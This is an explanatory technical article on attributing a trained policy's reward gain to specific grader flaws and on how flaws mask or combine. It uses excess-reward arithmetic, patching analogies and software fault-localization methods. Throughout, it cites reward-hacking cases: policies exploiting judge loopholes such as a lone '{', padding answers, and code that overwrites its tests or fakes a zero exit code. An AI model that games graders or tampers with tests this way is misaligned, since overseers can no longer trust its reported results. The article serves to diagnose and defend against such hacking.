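# Diagnosing which of several interacting grader flaws a trained policy exploits

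## What it means to attribute a reward gain to grader flaws

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, called the policy, by trial and error. The policy produces an output, a grader assigns that output a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded outputs more likely. When the policy is a language model, its outputs are responses to prompts, and a common algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

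The algorithm has access only to the score, not to what the designers wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a well-known case from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

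Reward hacking occurs when training raises the measured reward through behaviour that fails the real objective. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues (2022), in which two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order. Skalse and colleagues also proved that, when the set of possible policies is rich enough, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is trivial, meaning it scores every policy the same. Nearly every imperfect grader is therefore hackable in principle, so an investigator learns very little about what a particular policy did from knowing that its grader is hackable.

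### Three kinds of grader

A flaw is a property of the grader that lets some outputs score higher than they deserve, and an exploit is a behaviour of the policy that gains reward through one or more flaws. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three main kinds of grader for language models, and each tends to fail in a different way.

A learned reward model predicts which of two responses people would prefer. It reduces people's many reasons for a preference to one number, and surface habits that correlated with approval can earn reward by themselves. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a counselling policy trained against a reward model built from psychologists' preferences. The share of replies opening with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%.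 By the end of a separate creative-writing run, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

The second kind is a language model acting as judge, which has flaws of its own. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested judges that compared an answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer. One judge accepted a lone "{" as correct on 63% of problems.

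Programs can also do the grading, usually by running tests on code or checking a final answer. They apply their rule exactly, but the rule may check too little. The training tasks in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) are programming problems with about three tests each, and a wrong program that passes all three will pass them every time it appears. An extended version of the same suite has about 105 tests per task.

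### Three questions that sound alike

Suppose the reward has risen and the grader is known to have several flaws. "Which flaw was it?" can then mean any of the following:

- Which flaws does the grader have?
- Which flaws do the policy's outputs profit from now?
- Which flaws drove the gain during training?

An audit of the grader alone can show which flaws exist. Identifying which of them currently raise the policy's reward also requires the trained policy's outputs. Those final outputs may no longer contain evidence of which flaws drove the reward gain during training.

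A policy may never exploit a flaw in its grader. In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, only 19 of the ordinary starting policy's 174,760 responses matched any of the fourteen patterns known to fool judges. When this policy was trained against the judge that readily accepts "{", it produced five such responses in 76,800 samples, and exploitation never started. Exploitation began only after the researchers fine-tuned the policy to produce the patterns occasionally. Even then, each of the twelve main runs in which exploitation took hold involved only one or two of the fourteen patterns.

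A flaw can go unexploited because it is unreliable, as well as because it is rare. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) collects results on graders with deliberate errors. When the grader wrongly accepted responses marked by the word "python", the share of correct first attempts fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The policy did not exploit an error that occurred only half the time, because the triggering behaviour's advantage over the alternatives was too small. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) attributes the damage from errors of this kind mainly to how often the triggering behaviour appears at the start of training and how well it agrees with the true reward.

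A policy may also leave one flaw unexploited while it can exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that their policy's expressed confidence stayed at its starting level under ordinary training and rose only once they penalised length. An audit of the unpenalised policy's outputs would have given no reason to worry about confident wording.

Two runs by Lyu and colleagues show most plainly that the flaw a policy exploits now can differ from the one that started the behaviour. They prepared a policy to write "{" in about 2% of cases and the empty opener "Thought process:" in about 1%. The judge accepted the opener 86% of the time and "{" 69% of the time. In both runs "{" spread first because the policy was writing it more often, but by step 300 the opener had replaced it. They explain this by the group average. Early on, almost any accepted string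 beats the average, so the string that collects rewards fastest spreads first. Once "{" fills most of each group, the average rises to the acceptance rate of "{", and only a string the judge accepts more often can still gain. An investigator who looked only at the finished policy would identify the opener and miss the flaw that started the exploitation.

A single passing output can also reveal a weakness in the grader without showing that the agent passed by exploiting it. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), a study of coding agents that pass tests they should have failed, distinguishes these two findings, and some of its cases support only the first.

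### Excess reward

To put numbers on any of this, take a fixed set of outputs and grade it more than once. A flaw is open if the grader still has it, and closed if someone has repaired or blocked it. The clean score of an output is the score it gets when every known flaw is closed. For any set of flaws S, the excess reward is

v(S) = mean score with only the flaws in S open − mean clean score.

Both terms are computed on the same outputs, so better answers cannot explain a difference between them. The excess is zero by definition when no flaws are open. If N is the set of all known flaws, v(N) is how much the training grader overscores these outputs. Because different policies write different outputs, v depends on the policy as well as the grader.

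Several researchers already measure something close to v(N). *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines a "reward-correctness gap" as the mean reward from a faulty checker minus correctness under a strict one. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) track the difference between a biased and a clean score on the same outputs during training. These measures compare having all flaws open with having all of them closed. Telling several flaws apart also requires the values of v when only some are open, which is why v takes a set as its argument.

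Undiscovered flaws still inflate the clean score, which makes v(N) too small. The reference grader can also be too harsh, which makes v(N) too large. Zhang audited all 2,821 of one model's programs that earned reward on the original tests but failed the extended ones, and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. The rest mostly failed for other reasons, such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. Counting all 2,821 programs as excess would have roughly doubled the figure.

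### Splitting the gain

For any policy, the mean reward equals the mean clean score plus v(N). Write this down for the trained policy and for the starting policy, on the same prompts, and subtract:

reward gain = (clean score, trained − clean score, starting) + (v(N), trained − v(N), starting).

The first bracket is real improvement, as measured by the clean grader. Only the second can be attributed to flaws, and the two can have opposite signs. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a task whose true score can be computed exactly. The policy explains why an access rule allowed or blocked a request by citing the features that decided it. One deliberately degraded grader checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Citing every feature always passes that check, and the policy learned to pad its explanations.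 Its clean score, given by the exact grader, fell by 0.064, from 0.731 to 0.667. Its final score under the degraded grader was 0.940, an excess of 0.273 over the clean score.

The 0.273 includes any excess reward the starting policy already received, for instance by citing a few spare features, and this must be subtracted to find how much training added. How much this matters depends on the case, and it matters a great deal in Zhang's programming experiment. The policy trained on the original tests collected 8.37 points more training reward than one trained on the extended tests. Flaws in the original tests inflated its reward throughout training, but there is little sign that training had taught it to exploit them. Among its rewarded programs, the share that failed the extended tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no reliable trend, and samples from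 the untrained models contained the same wrong outputs.

Even if the share of passing programs that are wrong stays constant, the excess rises with the pass rate. If that share is 15%, a policy that passes 50% of its tasks has an excess of 7.5 points, and one that passes 60% has an excess of 9 points. The subtraction therefore has to use v(N) itself.

Other groups correct for the starting point differently. Lyu and colleagues count a pattern as exploited only when its rate has risen at least five percentage points above its value at step 0. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, look only at grading criteria that the training judge has newly credited since the previous checkpoint. Exploitation did grow in their medical run with a weak judge, where the share of those new credits that three stronger judges all rejected rose from 39%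 to 65%.

Training can also shrink the share of reward that comes from a grader flaw. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a grader that accepted one wrong answer per problem. At the start, 12.8% of the model's rewarded probability went to wrong answers. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training cut this to 2.5%. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, it averaged 16.0% but varied widely between runs, and a larger learning rate pushed it far higher. Researchers disagree over whether policies inherit their exploits from the base model or acquire them in training, and these results suggest that it depends on the grader and the training settings. Attributing a reward gain to grader flaws therefore requires scoring the starting policy too.

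### An invented example

The following case is invented, and its numbers come from no experiment. A judge scores customer-support answers from 0 to 100 and has three flaws:

- L: long answers gain points.
- C: confident wording gains points.
- K: the judge does not check citations, so an invented reference scores as well as a real one.

With all three flaws open, excess rises from 0 for the starting policy to 22 for the trained policy. If the mean reward rose by 30 points over training, 8 of those points came from a better clean score and 22 from excess.

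The 22 points still have to be divided among L, C and K, and the total doesn't show how. Three flaws make eight possible sets, from none open to all open, and only two values are known so far, 0 for none and 22 for all. The trained policy's answers may be long, confident and full of references even if only one or two of these habits produce the 22-point gain. Each additional flaw doubles the number of sets, so 14 flaws, the number of patterns in the study by Lyu and colleagues, would give 16,384.

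### How far experiments have got

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have taken a policy trained against a grader with several known flaws and worked out which of them, alone or in combination, account for the excess reward. Lyu and colleagues come closest. They predict which of fourteen patterns a policy will exploit first, and they check some predictions by blocking a pattern and training again. However, their detectors assign each response to at most one pattern, and a successful pattern displaces the others, so their results cannot show two flaws jointly raising the reward for the same response.

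Most other work studies flaws one at a time. Arunkumar and colleagues trained against seven kinds of degraded grader, each with one defect, in separate runs. *IR³* (2026) starts from known hacked responses and computes how much each feature of a reconstructed reward contributes to their scores, then flags features that are two standard deviations above normal. This is a kind of attribution, but it scores each feature separately.

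Real outputs can show several suspect behaviours at once. In the study by Baldo and colleagues, the average counselling reply at the end of ordinary training showed more than four of the twenty suspect behaviours they had catalogued, almost three times as many as at the start.

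## How flaws combine and hide one another

When a policy's answers show several suspect behaviours, the obvious experiment is to close one flaw, regrade the same answers and measure how far the score falls. This leave-one-out test keeps all the other flaws open. An add-one-in test starts with every known flaw closed and opens one. If each flaw raised the score independently, the two tests would agree, and the individual effects would add up to the total excess v(N). But sometimes either of two flaws is enough to earn the same reward, or both are needed to earn it, and then a test can show no effect for an important flaw.

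### Four ways two flaws can combine

Two flaws are additive if each raises the score by the same amount whether or not the other has been fixed. Suppose a judge marks answers against a rubric, and flattery earns 5 undeserved points for tone while bullet points earn 8 for structure. An answer with both earns 13 undeserved points, and fixing either flaw removes only that flaw's points.

Flaws are redundant when any one of them is enough to earn the same reward. For example, a coding grader might accept either an exit code of zero, which a program returns when it finishes without an error, or a printed line reporting that all tests passed. A program that fakes both will still pass if only one of the flaws is fixed.

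Jointly necessary flaws increase the policy's reward only when all of them are present. For example, if the policy's code can overwrite the test file and the grader never compares that file with the original, the policy can replace the tests with ones that always pass. Fixing either flaw prevents this.

Blocking occurs when one unfixed flaw prevents a policy from gaining reward through another. Imagine a judge that processes only the first 1,000 words of an answer, so later mistakes don't lower the score. The judge also overrates answers that end with a confident summary, but in a long answer the summary falls after the cut-off and doesn't raise the score. If a developer removes the limit, the judge will start penalizing the late mistakes but also start rewarding the summary.

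The table gives invented values of the excess reward for each case.

| Combination | Only A open | Only B open | Both open | Drop from closing A | Drop from closing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 5 | 8 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Redundant | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Jointly necessary | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| A blocks B | 6 | 9 | 6 | −3 | 0 |

The −3 in the last row means that closing A raises the excess from 6 to 9, because the repair exposes a second flaw. A developer who saw this increase might conclude that the repair was faulty and undo it.

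Real flaws will often fall between these cases. If a grader adds 10 points for length alone, 10 for confidence alone, and 14 for both, closing either flaw removes only 4 points from a response that has both. A leave-one-out test therefore detects both flaws but understates the effect of each.

The scoring scale also affects how flaws combine. Under a pass/fail grader, two flaws cannot both add to the score of the same output. Their effects can be additive only in the average score, when each flaw passes different outputs that would otherwise fail. A maximum score has a similar effect. An answer that deserves 95 out of 100 can gain at most 5 points, however many flaws inflate its score. The same two flaws may therefore be additive on weak answers and nearly redundant on strong ones.

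### The customer-support judge, worked through

Suppose the 22 points of excess in the customer-support example arise from L (length), C (confident wording) and K (unchecked citations) as follows. The judge pays 10 points for an air of thoroughness, and either length or confident wording is enough to create it. It pays another 12 for an air of authority, which takes both confident wording and a reference that nobody checks. The excess for each of the eight sets is then:

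| Open flaws | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| L | 10 |
| C | 10 |
| K | 0 |
| L, C | 10 |
| L, K | 10 |
| C, K | 22 |
| L, C, K | 22 |

The leave-one-out effect of a flaw is 22 minus the value with that flaw closed. Its add-one-in effect is the value with only that flaw open.

| Flaw | Leave-one-out effect | Add-one-in effect |
|---|---|---|
| L | 22 − 22 = 0 | 10 |
| C | 22 − 10 = 12 | 10 |
| K | 22 − 10 = 12 | 0 |

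An investigator who ran only the leave-one-out test would rule out the length flaw, L. The policy loses no points when L is closed, because confident wording still earns the same 10. This is masking, where one flaw hides another's effect from a test. An investigator who ran only the add-one-in test would instead rule out the unchecked citations, because they earn no points unless confident wording does too.

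Adding up the effects is a poor check on either test, because both sums are within two points of the true total of 22 even though both tests divide the points wrongly. The leave-one-out effects sum to 24 because they count the 12 points for authority twice, once under C and once under K, and leave out the 10 points for thoroughness. The add-one-in effects sum to 20 because they count the 10 points for thoroughness twice and leave out the 12 for authority.

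The mistake would lead to the wrong repairs. Fixing C and K, the two flaws with large leave-one-out effects, still leaves an excess of 10 from length. Fixing L and K leaves 10 from confident wording. L and C are the only pair whose repair brings the excess on these answers to zero, but the leave-one-out test had ruled out L.

### Measuring the interaction

A single number shows how far two flaws A and B depart from being additive. The pairwise interaction is

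I(A, B) = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none).

It compares what the two flaws pay together with the sum of what they pay apart. For the three pairs in the example:

- I(L, C) = 10 − 10 − 10 + 0 = −10
- I(C, K) = 22 − 10 − 0 + 0 = 12
- I(L, K) = 10 − 10 − 0 + 0 = 0

Length and confidence can each earn the same 10 points, so together they raise the score by 10 points less than the sum of their separate effects. Another 12 points require both confidence and unchecked citations, so that pair raises the score by 12 points more than the sum. Length and citations do not interact. Factorial experiments estimate scaled versions of these interactions, while Shapley values, a method from game theory, average each flaw's effect over every order in which the flaws could be made exploitable.

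A negative interaction can mean either redundancy or blocking. In the earlier table of invented cases, the interaction is −10 for the redundant pair and −9 for the blocking pair. Only blocking flaws can yield fewer points together than one of them yields alone, as the blocking pair does with 6 points against 9.

An interaction of zero also doesn't prove that two flaws are additive, because v is an average over many answers. The flaws could be redundant on half of the answers, with an interaction of −10, and jointly necessary on the other half, with an interaction of +10, which would average to zero. Computing the interaction separately for each answer avoids this problem if the grader's scores are stable enough.

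The formula's last term, v(none), matters only when the investigator measures the same interaction with a third flaw open. With K open, the interaction of L and C is v(LCK) − v(LK) − v(CK) + v(K), or 22 − 10 − 22 + 0, which is again −10. The interactions of the other two pairs don't change either, so in this example the three single-flaw effects and the pairwise interactions describe the judge completely.

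Flaws can hide one another from tests that change one flaw at a time. Suppose a coding grader has three flaws: the policy's code can overwrite the tests, the grader does not check for changes to them, and it accepts an exit code of zero as proof of success. A program that rewrites the tests and also forces the exit code to zero passes if the first two flaws are both open or if the exit-code flaw is open. Closing any one flaw changes nothing, so a leave-one-out test identifies none of them. An add-one-in test, which opens each flaw with the others closed, identifies only the exit-code flaw. Both tests therefore miss the two flaws that let the program replace its tests. The interaction between those two flaws is 1 on this program when the exit-code flaw is closed, but 0 when it is open, because the program then passes regardless of the other two. Even a test of the right pair can therefore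 miss their combined effect if it leaves the exit-code flaw open.

### The same asymmetry inside neural networks

Researchers who study the internal workings of neural networks have had the same problem. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a technique that copies activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes, from one run into another. A researcher might run a language model on "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", copy one component's output from the second run into the first, and see whether the model's answer moves from Rome towards Paris.

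Researchers can swap activations in two directions. In noising, they start from the "clean" run, which shows the behaviour being studied, and overwrite one component's activations with those from a "corrupted" run. If the behaviour breaks, that component was necessary for it. In denoising, they start from the corrupted run and restore one component's activations from the clean run. If the behaviour comes back, that component was sufficient to restore it.

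Heimersheim and Nanda describe a small circuit in which components A and B feed a third component, C. If C needs both inputs (an AND structure), noising either one breaks the behaviour, so the experiment identifies both. Denoising only one does nothing, because the other is still corrupted. If either input is enough for C (an OR structure), the results reverse. Denoising either input restores the behaviour, while noising only one has no effect, because the other still carries the signal.

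For a grader, the behaviour to explain is the excess reward, so the "clean" run in patching corresponds, confusingly, to the grader with all its flaws open. Noising one component corresponds to closing one flaw, the leave-one-out test, which misses redundant flaws. Denoising corresponds to opening one flaw, the add-one-in test, which misses jointly necessary ones. These limitations depend only on how the parts combine, so they apply to graders without any new experiment. Finding out how often graders contain redundant or jointly necessary flaws would require empirical work.

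In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the asymmetry to classify connections. They add a third structure, the ADDER, in which each input contributes its own share, and they run both noising and denoising patching on every connection in the network. Connections that appear only under noising belong to AND gates, those that appear only under denoising belong to OR gates, and those that appear under both belong to ADDERs.

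They checked the rule on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". For each component, they removed one or two incoming connections of the same type, and repeated this 30 times. As the definitions predict, removing one AND connection disturbed the output about as much as removing two. Removing one OR connection had little effect, and removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one.

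The rule correctly classifies two of the customer-support judge's three flaws. Only the add-one-in test finds L, so the rule marks it as part of an OR. Only the leave-one-out test finds K, so the rule marks it as part of an AND. Both tests find C, so the rule would wrongly mark it as additive, when C is in an OR with L and in an AND with K. In a network, a component that feeds two gates does so through two connections, which a researcher can patch separately. But closing a flaw in a grader usually removes all the reward that depends on it, so running both tests shows that C matters but not how. Showing how requires the pairwise interactions.

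If noising finds many more connections than denoising, the rule misclassifies some ADDER connections as AND connections, so Chen and colleagues adjust the two searches until they return equal numbers of connections. An investigator of grader flaws faces the same risk if one test uses a stricter threshold than the other for what counts as an effect.

The other warning is that a search will keep only one connection from an OR gate if it permanently removes every connection whose removal seems harmless. The order of the search can determine which one it keeps. Suppose K is already closed and an investigator closes L, sees no change and leaves it closed. C then looks responsible for all 10 remaining points. If the investigator had closed C first, L would have looked responsible instead.

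Chen and colleagues also found that the inputs of an OR gate almost always performed the same function in the model, whereas AND gates typically combined different functions. If graders behave similarly, flaws that create the same impression, such as length and confidence, would be the first to check for redundancy. This is a guess, since nobody appears to have tested it on graders.

### How common interference is in software

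Programmers have dealt with simultaneous faults for much longer, and they have measured how often the faults interfere with one another. Much of this work concerns fault localization, in which a tool records which lines of a program each test executes and ranks the lines by how strongly their execution correlates with failure. In *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization*, de Souza, Chaim and Kon (2016) survey the field and cite two figures for interference. Debroy and Wong found it in 67% of the programs they assessed, where some faults hid the incorrect behaviour of others and some helped other faults to show. DiGiuseppe and Jones reported a figure of 80%.

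The figure has a narrower meaning in the original paper, DiGiuseppe and Jones (2014), *Fault density, fault types, and spectra-based fault localization*. They took six C programs and created 72,017 faulty versions, each with between one and seventeen faults. They counted interference when adding a fault meant that a developer would have to read at least ten times as much of the program to find some existing fault. This happened in over 80% of the versions with at least six faults, and in all versions with fifteen or more. The 80% is therefore a share of program versions with many faults, and it concerns how hard a fault is to find, not whether it still causes failures.

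A small example in the same paper shows how this happens. A program has one bug in each branch of an "if" statement. Two tests pass, and two fail, each because of a different bug. When the tool uses all four tests, every line gets the same suspicion score of 70, so the ranking is useless. If either failing test is removed, the bug behind the other one rises to the top of the ranking. With all four tests, each bug causes only half of the failures, which weakens its correlation with failure so much that it scores the same as correct code.

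The interference also affected some faults much more than others. Even with seventeen faults, a developer typically had to read only about 6% of the program to reach the easiest one, compared with about 4% when there was a single fault, but the remaining faults became much harder to find. In one sequence of versions of the compression program gzip, new faults changed the path through the code so much that no failing test executed certain older faults any more. This resembles blocking, and DiGiuseppe and Jones point out that a developer may therefore fix one fault, see a test fail that used to pass, and wrongly conclude that the fix introduced a new bug.

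*An insight of double-faults interactions in program*, a fault-injection study of a standard set of small test programs, reports a far lower figure, with a probability below 1% that two faults interfere. Part of the gap comes from counting pairs rather than whole programs. Six faults form 15 pairs, and if each pair interfered independently with a probability of 1%, about 14% of six-fault programs would contain at least one interfering pair. That is still far below 80%, so the definition of interference and the choice of programs must also account for much of the difference.

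Researchers also disagree about how often the problem arises in practice. de Souza and colleagues cite a study of 72 open-source projects in which 82.5% of bug-fixing commits dealt with a single fault, but they add that those commits may contain other faults nobody has noticed. In *Debugging the Undebuggable*, Al-Bataineh (2025) still describes programs with several faults as hard for current debugging and repair tools, and proposes a formal model of how faults interact that includes masking, synergy and cascading.

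None of these percentages can be used as an estimate for graders. In the software experiments, researchers planted many of the faults and ran fixed test suites, whereas reinforcement learning changes the outputs that reach the grader and favours those that earn high reward. Interactions could be rarer than in software if training settles on one or two exploits, as it did for Lyu and colleagues. They could also be more common if the policy learns to combine suspect behaviours in one reply, as the counselling policy of Baldo and colleagues did.

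### Faults that share failures

Software research also offers a way to describe how two faults overlap. Cellier, Ducasse and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mining-based Techniques*, compare the sets of failed tests that detect each fault, and distinguish four kinds of dependency:

- Mutually strongly dependent: the same failed tests detect both faults.
- Strongly dependent: every failed test that detects one fault also detects the other, but not the reverse.
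- Loosely dependent: some failed tests detect both, and each fault also has failed tests of its own.
- Independent: no failed test detects both.

One example is a program that classifies triangles by side length. Three of the faults planted in it are in the branches for scalene, isosceles and equilateral triangles. No triangle goes through more than one of these branches, so the faults are independent and a developer can look for them in any order.

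For a grader, the natural counterpart of a failed test is an output that scores higher than it deserves. Part of the scheme carries over directly. If no output gains from both of two flaws, and neither flaw changes how much the other adds to a score, their effects on the average score add up. An investigator can then study each flaw using the outputs that gain from it.

At the other extreme, the scheme is too coarse. In both the program that fakes two signs of success and the program that replaces its own tests, two flaws are behind the same overscored output. Cellier and colleagues would class both pairs as mutually strongly dependent. Yet one pair is redundant, so a developer has to close both flaws, while the other is jointly necessary, so closing either is enough. The overlap between sets of outputs is not enough to distinguish these cases.

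A grader flaw produces a high score, unlike a software fault, which shows up as a failed test. The high score looks like success until someone compares it with the clean score, so listing the overscored outputs is already part of the diagnosis.

Cellier and colleagues stress that the kind of dependency between two faults can change with the test suite. If developers only add tests, it can change in only one direction. For example, independent faults can become loosely dependent, but loosely dependent faults stay that way. When a policy is trained, the dependency can change in either direction, because each checkpoint replaces the old outputs with new ones. Early in training, some answers may be long and others confident. If the policy later writes only answers that are both, a flaw that rewards length and a flaw that rewards confidence will affect the same outputs, where before they affected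 different ones. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a related problem inside networks, where the components responsible for a task shifted substantially during fine-tuning, even for tasks the model had already mastered.

Outputs without a problem can sometimes help separate flaws. Cellier and colleagues note that passing tests can separate two faults that share all their failures, if those tests execute one faulty line more often than the other. The equivalent for the customer-support judge would be a long, hesitant answer, whose score would show the effect of length without confidence. If the policy has stopped writing such answers, this comparison isn't available. The investigator can still separate L from C by grading the existing answers with a version of the judge that has only one of the two flaws, since this changes the judge but not the answers.

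## What outputs and training logs can show

Grading the same answers with only one flaw open requires a partly repaired judge. An investigator often starts with only a training log, which records the prompts, the policy's outputs and their scores at each step. Software developers get a similar record from running a test suite, and they use it to list suspect lines before they change any code.

### Ranking flaws by association

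Spectrum-based fault localization, the method behind the suspicion rankings described earlier, can be applied to a grader by treating outputs as tests and flaw signatures as lines of code. A signature is a visible feature that a particular flaw would reward, such as a citation of a nonexistent paper. An output with a high reward and a low clean score is a hack, and it counts as a failed test. Ordinary training logs don't contain clean scores, so the investigator has to obtain them for at least a sample of the outputs.

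A widely used formula, Ochiai, needs three counts for each signature: the hacks that carry it (a), the hacks that lack it (b) and the other outputs that carry it (c). The suspicion score is

Ochiai = a / √((a + b)(a + c)).

This is the geometric mean of the share of hacks that carry the signature and the share of outputs with the signature that are hacks. It reaches 1 only when every hack carries the signature and no other output does.

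In this invented example, a judge has scored 200 answers, 100 of them hacks. The last column gives each signature's score under Tarantula, an older formula that divides the signature's rate among the hacks by the sum of its rates among the hacks and among the other answers.

| Signature | Hacks with it | Others with it | Ochiai | Tarantula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 90 | 60 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
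| Confident wording | 60 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Unchecked citation | 40 | 0 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

Ochiai gives length a score of 90 / √(100 × 150), or 0.73, and citations a score of 40 / √(100 × 40), or 0.63. Tarantula ranks the same three signatures in the opposite order because it doesn't account for how many hacks a signature covers. It would also give 1.00 to a signature found in a single hack and nowhere else.

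Choosing a better formula is unlikely to identify which flaw the policy exploits. De Souza and colleagues describe one comparison in which Ochiai located software faults better than Tarantula, and another in which none of 20 association measures from statistics and data mining brought a significant improvement.

The larger problem is that the top-ranked signature may be idle, meaning that the grader doesn't reward it. Suppose this judge ignores length, and that it scored 40 of the hacks too highly for their citations and the other 60 too highly for their confident wording. Most of the hacks are long because citations and confident wording take up room, and many of the other answers are long because these questions take space to answer thoroughly. Length still ranks first under Ochiai, but fixing a supposed length flaw would change nothing. A judge that rewarded length and ignored confident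 wording could have produced the same counts.

*ACDC* (2017), a paper on automatic program repair, describes confounding bias, in which an event appears to cause a failure but a third variable causes both. It suggests this bias as a reason why suspicion scores produce so many false positives. *Inforence* (2017) describes a partial remedy for software. Researchers use the program's code to work out which statements directly control a given statement or feed data into it, then adjust for whether those statements ran. Training a policy reinforces whole outputs, so several behaviours can become more common together, and an investigator has no comparable code to show which of them earned the reward.

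Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a real case of an idle signature in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest, with a reward that included 0.02 points for each message sent during movement phases. The policy began to send duplicate messages and to write duplicate entries in its private diary, which added nothing to the reward. An association ranking could easily place the two kinds of duplicate close together. Yan and colleagues could separate them because they knew the reward formula, but nobody has such a formula for a learned reward model or a language-model judge.

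### Explaining every hack with a few flaws

One fault can push another down such a ranking, as it did in the software experiments described earlier. *Improving Spectrum-Based Localization of Multiple Faults by Iterative Test Suite Reduction* (Callaghan and Fischer, 2023) proposes FLITSR to counter this, a two-phase method that looks for a set of program elements that together account for every failed test.

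In the first phase, FLITSR takes the top-ranked element, sets aside every failed test that ran it, and ranks the elements again on the remaining tests. It repeats this until no failed tests are left. Callaghan and Fischer call the picked elements a span. In the second phase, FLITSR goes through the span from the last pick to the first and drops any element whose failed tests the later picks already cover. The remaining elements form a basis, a set from which nothing can be dropped without leaving some failure unexplained.

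The second phase matters because the first line picked can be one with no fault. In Callaghan and Fischer's example program, three standard formulas all rank the same correct line first. That line runs in only three tests, and all three fail because a faulty line earlier in the program wrongly sends execution there. FLITSR also picks the correct line first, but by the end of the first phase it has picked the faulty lines too. These cover the same three failures, so the second phase drops the correct line.

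The invented judge shows how this would work on a grader. Ninety of the 100 hacks are long. Suppose five of the ten short ones contain an unchecked citation, the other five are confidently worded, and no hack has both features.

1. Length ranks first, so FLITSR picks it and sets aside the 90 long hacks.
2. Among the ten that remain, citations score 0.71 and confident wording 0.32, so it picks citations and sets aside five more.
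3. Confident wording accounts for the last five.
4. Going back, confident wording covers 60 hacks and citations cover the other 40. Length covers nothing that these two do not, so FLITSR drops it.

The result is correct, but it depends on ten answers out of 200. If all ten short hacks had contained citations, the search would have ended after the second step without considering confident wording. The basis would then have been length and citations, even though the policy exploits confident wording and not citations.

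A signature that nearly every output carries causes a different failure. Callaghan and Fischer add a test that exposes a fault in the first line of a function. Every test of that function runs the line, so once FLITSR picks it, the algorithm sets aside all the function's remaining failures and misses two other faults. A trained policy can easily cause the same problem, for example by starting every answer with the same phrase. In the invented case, such a phrase would score 0.71, higher than either of the flaws that earn reward. Late in training, with 180 hacks among 200 outputs, it would score 0.95 and could account for every hack by itself. Callaghan and Fischer's extended version, FLITSR\*, removes each basis it finds and searches again, placing the new elements lower in the ranking. In their example, it finds both missed faults in the second round.

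No such procedure can separate signatures that always occur together. Callaghan and Fischer call elements with identical records an ambiguity group, and every formula gives the elements in a group the same score. If a policy now writes only long, confident answers, length and confident wording form an ambiguity group.

Coverage also doesn't show how flaws combine. When a reward depends on two flaws together, both signatures appear on the same hacks. FLITSR can cover those hacks with just one of the signatures, so it may not report that the reward needed both flaws. De Souza and colleagues describe an earlier approach that could help. In it, Nainar and colleagues score pairs of conditions joined by "and" or "or" as well as single conditions. Fourteen signatures give 91 pairs to score, each on fewer outputs than either signature alone.

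FLITSR performed well on software when Callaghan and Fischer tested it on 75,000 faulty versions of 15 open-source Java projects. In versions with 32 planted faults, a developer working down the list produced by the best FLITSR\* variant would inspect 45% fewer correct methods before reaching the median fault than one using the best existing formula. The benefit on real faults varied considerably between projects.

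Nobody appears to have applied FLITSR, or Ochiai, to the flaws of a training grader. In the nearest published use on language models, *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) looks for the mistakes that cause teams of language-model agents to fail at a task. Its tool, FAMAS, runs the failed task another 20 times, uses a language model to convert each log into a list of actions, and ranks the actions by how strongly they are associated with failure. On 184 logs in which human experts had marked the decisive mistake, plain Ochiai ranked that mistake first in 21.74% of cases, compared with 14.36% for a random guess. A formula adapted to agents, which also accounts for how often each agent repeats an action, reached 29.35%. Tarantula reached 2.17%, perhaps because it gives the top score to every action that occurs only in failed runs, and Ge and colleagues counted a tie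 for first place as a miss. *TrajAudit* (2026) adds that FAMAS ignores the agents' written reasoning, where coding agents often leave the clearest signs of what went wrong.

### A test bed with planted flaws

To find out how well anyone can read a training log, researchers need runs in which they already know the flaw. Wang and colleagues built a test bed for this purpose in June 2026, called CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL). Two judges produce the reward. The first scores the answer against a rubric, and this is the clean score. The second looks only for one planted feature and returns 1 if it finds it and 0 if it does not:

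reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus.

Because CHERRL records the two parts separately, the excess reward at any step is half the share of outputs that earned the bonus. The clean judge is also a language model and has the usual flaws of such judges. Wang and colleagues compared its scores with human scores at 24 training steps and found an average difference of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

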